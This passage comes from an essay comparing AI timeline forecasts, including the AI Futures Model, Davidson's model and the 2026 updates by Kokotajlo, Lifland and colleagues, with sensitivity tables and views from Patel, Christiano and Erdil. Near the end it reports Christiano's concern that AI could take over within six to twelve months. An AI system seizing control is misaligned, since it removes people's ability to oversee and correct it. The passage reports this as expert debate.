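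The AI Futures Model has the opposite gap, because it leaves out AI's effects on chip design, manufacturing and the wider economy. The model gives a 43% chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder. Lifland raised this to 60%, largely because of these omissions.

### How far each assumption moves the date

Several of these forecasters have published how changing one assumption at a time affects the forecast date. The dates are for full automation in Davidson's model, a superhuman coder in the comparison with AI 2027, and an Automated Coder in Kokotajlo's version.

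| Model | Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Recent growth in effective compute | 2040 to late 2034 |
| Davidson | AI from 2024 could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks | 2040 to 2032 |
| Davidson | Both changes | 2040 to late 2028 |
| AI Futures Model, compared with AI 2027 | Less help from AI before it can do all the coding, and diminishing returns to research | about 2 years later |
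| AI Futures Model, compared with AI 2027 | Experiment compute as an input | about 1 year later |
| AI Futures Model, compared with AI 2027 | Slower growth in compute and staff | about 1 year later |
| AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's inputs | Exponential instead of superexponential time horizons | 5 years later, in 2034 |
| AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's inputs | Exponential, but doubling every 4 months | 2030 |

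The last two rows show that a faster measured pace can bring a forecast forward nearly as much as a bend in the curve. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to four and lowered the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

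Sensitivity tests help only if they cover a wide enough range. Cotra's forecast let readers change its inputs, but it still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical estimate. Astral Codex Ten notes that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had warned that the forecast was overconfident because it treated key inputs as fixed numbers. AI 2027 made the same mistake by fixing d, whereas Tadepalli varied all the inputs.

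By August, the AI Futures Project was trying to depend less on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also estimated when an Automated Coder would arrive from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and gives a date of May 2028.

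This avoids the question of whether the time horizon will become infinite, but it depends on knowing the current speed-up, and estimates from staff surveys are probably too high. The three forecasters' overall medians were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

### The November 2026 update

Until then, AI had been progressing more slowly than in AI 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%. METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecasters' minds. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets it as showing that AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, a speedup the scenario had placed five months later. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

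All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The table shows each method's date for a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Recent improvement in research taste continues at the same pace | July or September 2027 |
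| Gains in productivity reported by staff keep growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Automation of Anthropic's research tasks continues on trend | late 2027 |
| Each point on the capability index keeps adding more to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can sustain acceleration | during 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

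Several of these methods use Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The February date is the least reliable because it comes from the small fraction of simulations that matched the new estimate, most of which have unusually strong feedback. If the speed-up came partly from something the model leaves out, such as a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, those simulations would overestimate later progress. Requiring the simulations to also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moves the predicted dates later.

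The first row doesn't depend on this, since it gives 2027 even with no further acceleration. For such a near date, the important questions are how fast AI is improving now and how good its research taste already is. Taste is much harder to measure than coding ability.

### Why forecasters with the same data disagree

Dwarkesh Patel shortened his timeline at about the same time. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

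His main reason concerns task coverage, the share of research that AI can do. He again points to mathematics, where in 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve one of the famous Millennium Prize problems. Ord objects that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, while AI companies mostly want methods that work. He thinks persistently combining known ideas could be enough. An Anthropic researcher told him that someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, because many of its ingredients already existed.

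The argument makes high task coverage more plausible, but it has little bearing on compute. Unlike a mathematical proof, which needs no experiment, an idea for training a large model may work only at a scale that is expensive to test.

Paul Christiano, who had long argued for a slower takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better.

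A time horizon that starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months would reach about two and a half months of work after a year. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, it would reach about three and a half months. Someone who expects a transformation within the year must therefore believe either that AI at roughly this level can already do most AI research, or that the returns to research are high enough to shorten the doublings much faster.

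Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, is more sceptical. In a debate that Patel published in late November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040, which is later partly because automating every job takes longer than automating AI research. But his 20% is also far below the probability that the AI Futures Project's dates imply.

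Even if the time horizon grows exponentially rather than hyperbolically, it would pass 20 years of work by the end of 2029 at the recent pace. A median forecast of 2040 therefore requires progress to slow considerably, or much of the economy's work to be unlike the tasks METR measures.

Any of the four main parameters could have that effect. Returns to research might be below 1, as Erdil and two colleagues estimated for chess engines. Growth in compute might slow when investors reach their limit. Experiments and human work might be hard to replace (a low σ), or AI might be unable to do a large share of the tasks. All of these constraints are consistent with the evidence that AI has sped up research at Anthropic, because each might not matter until AI has taken over the easier tasks.
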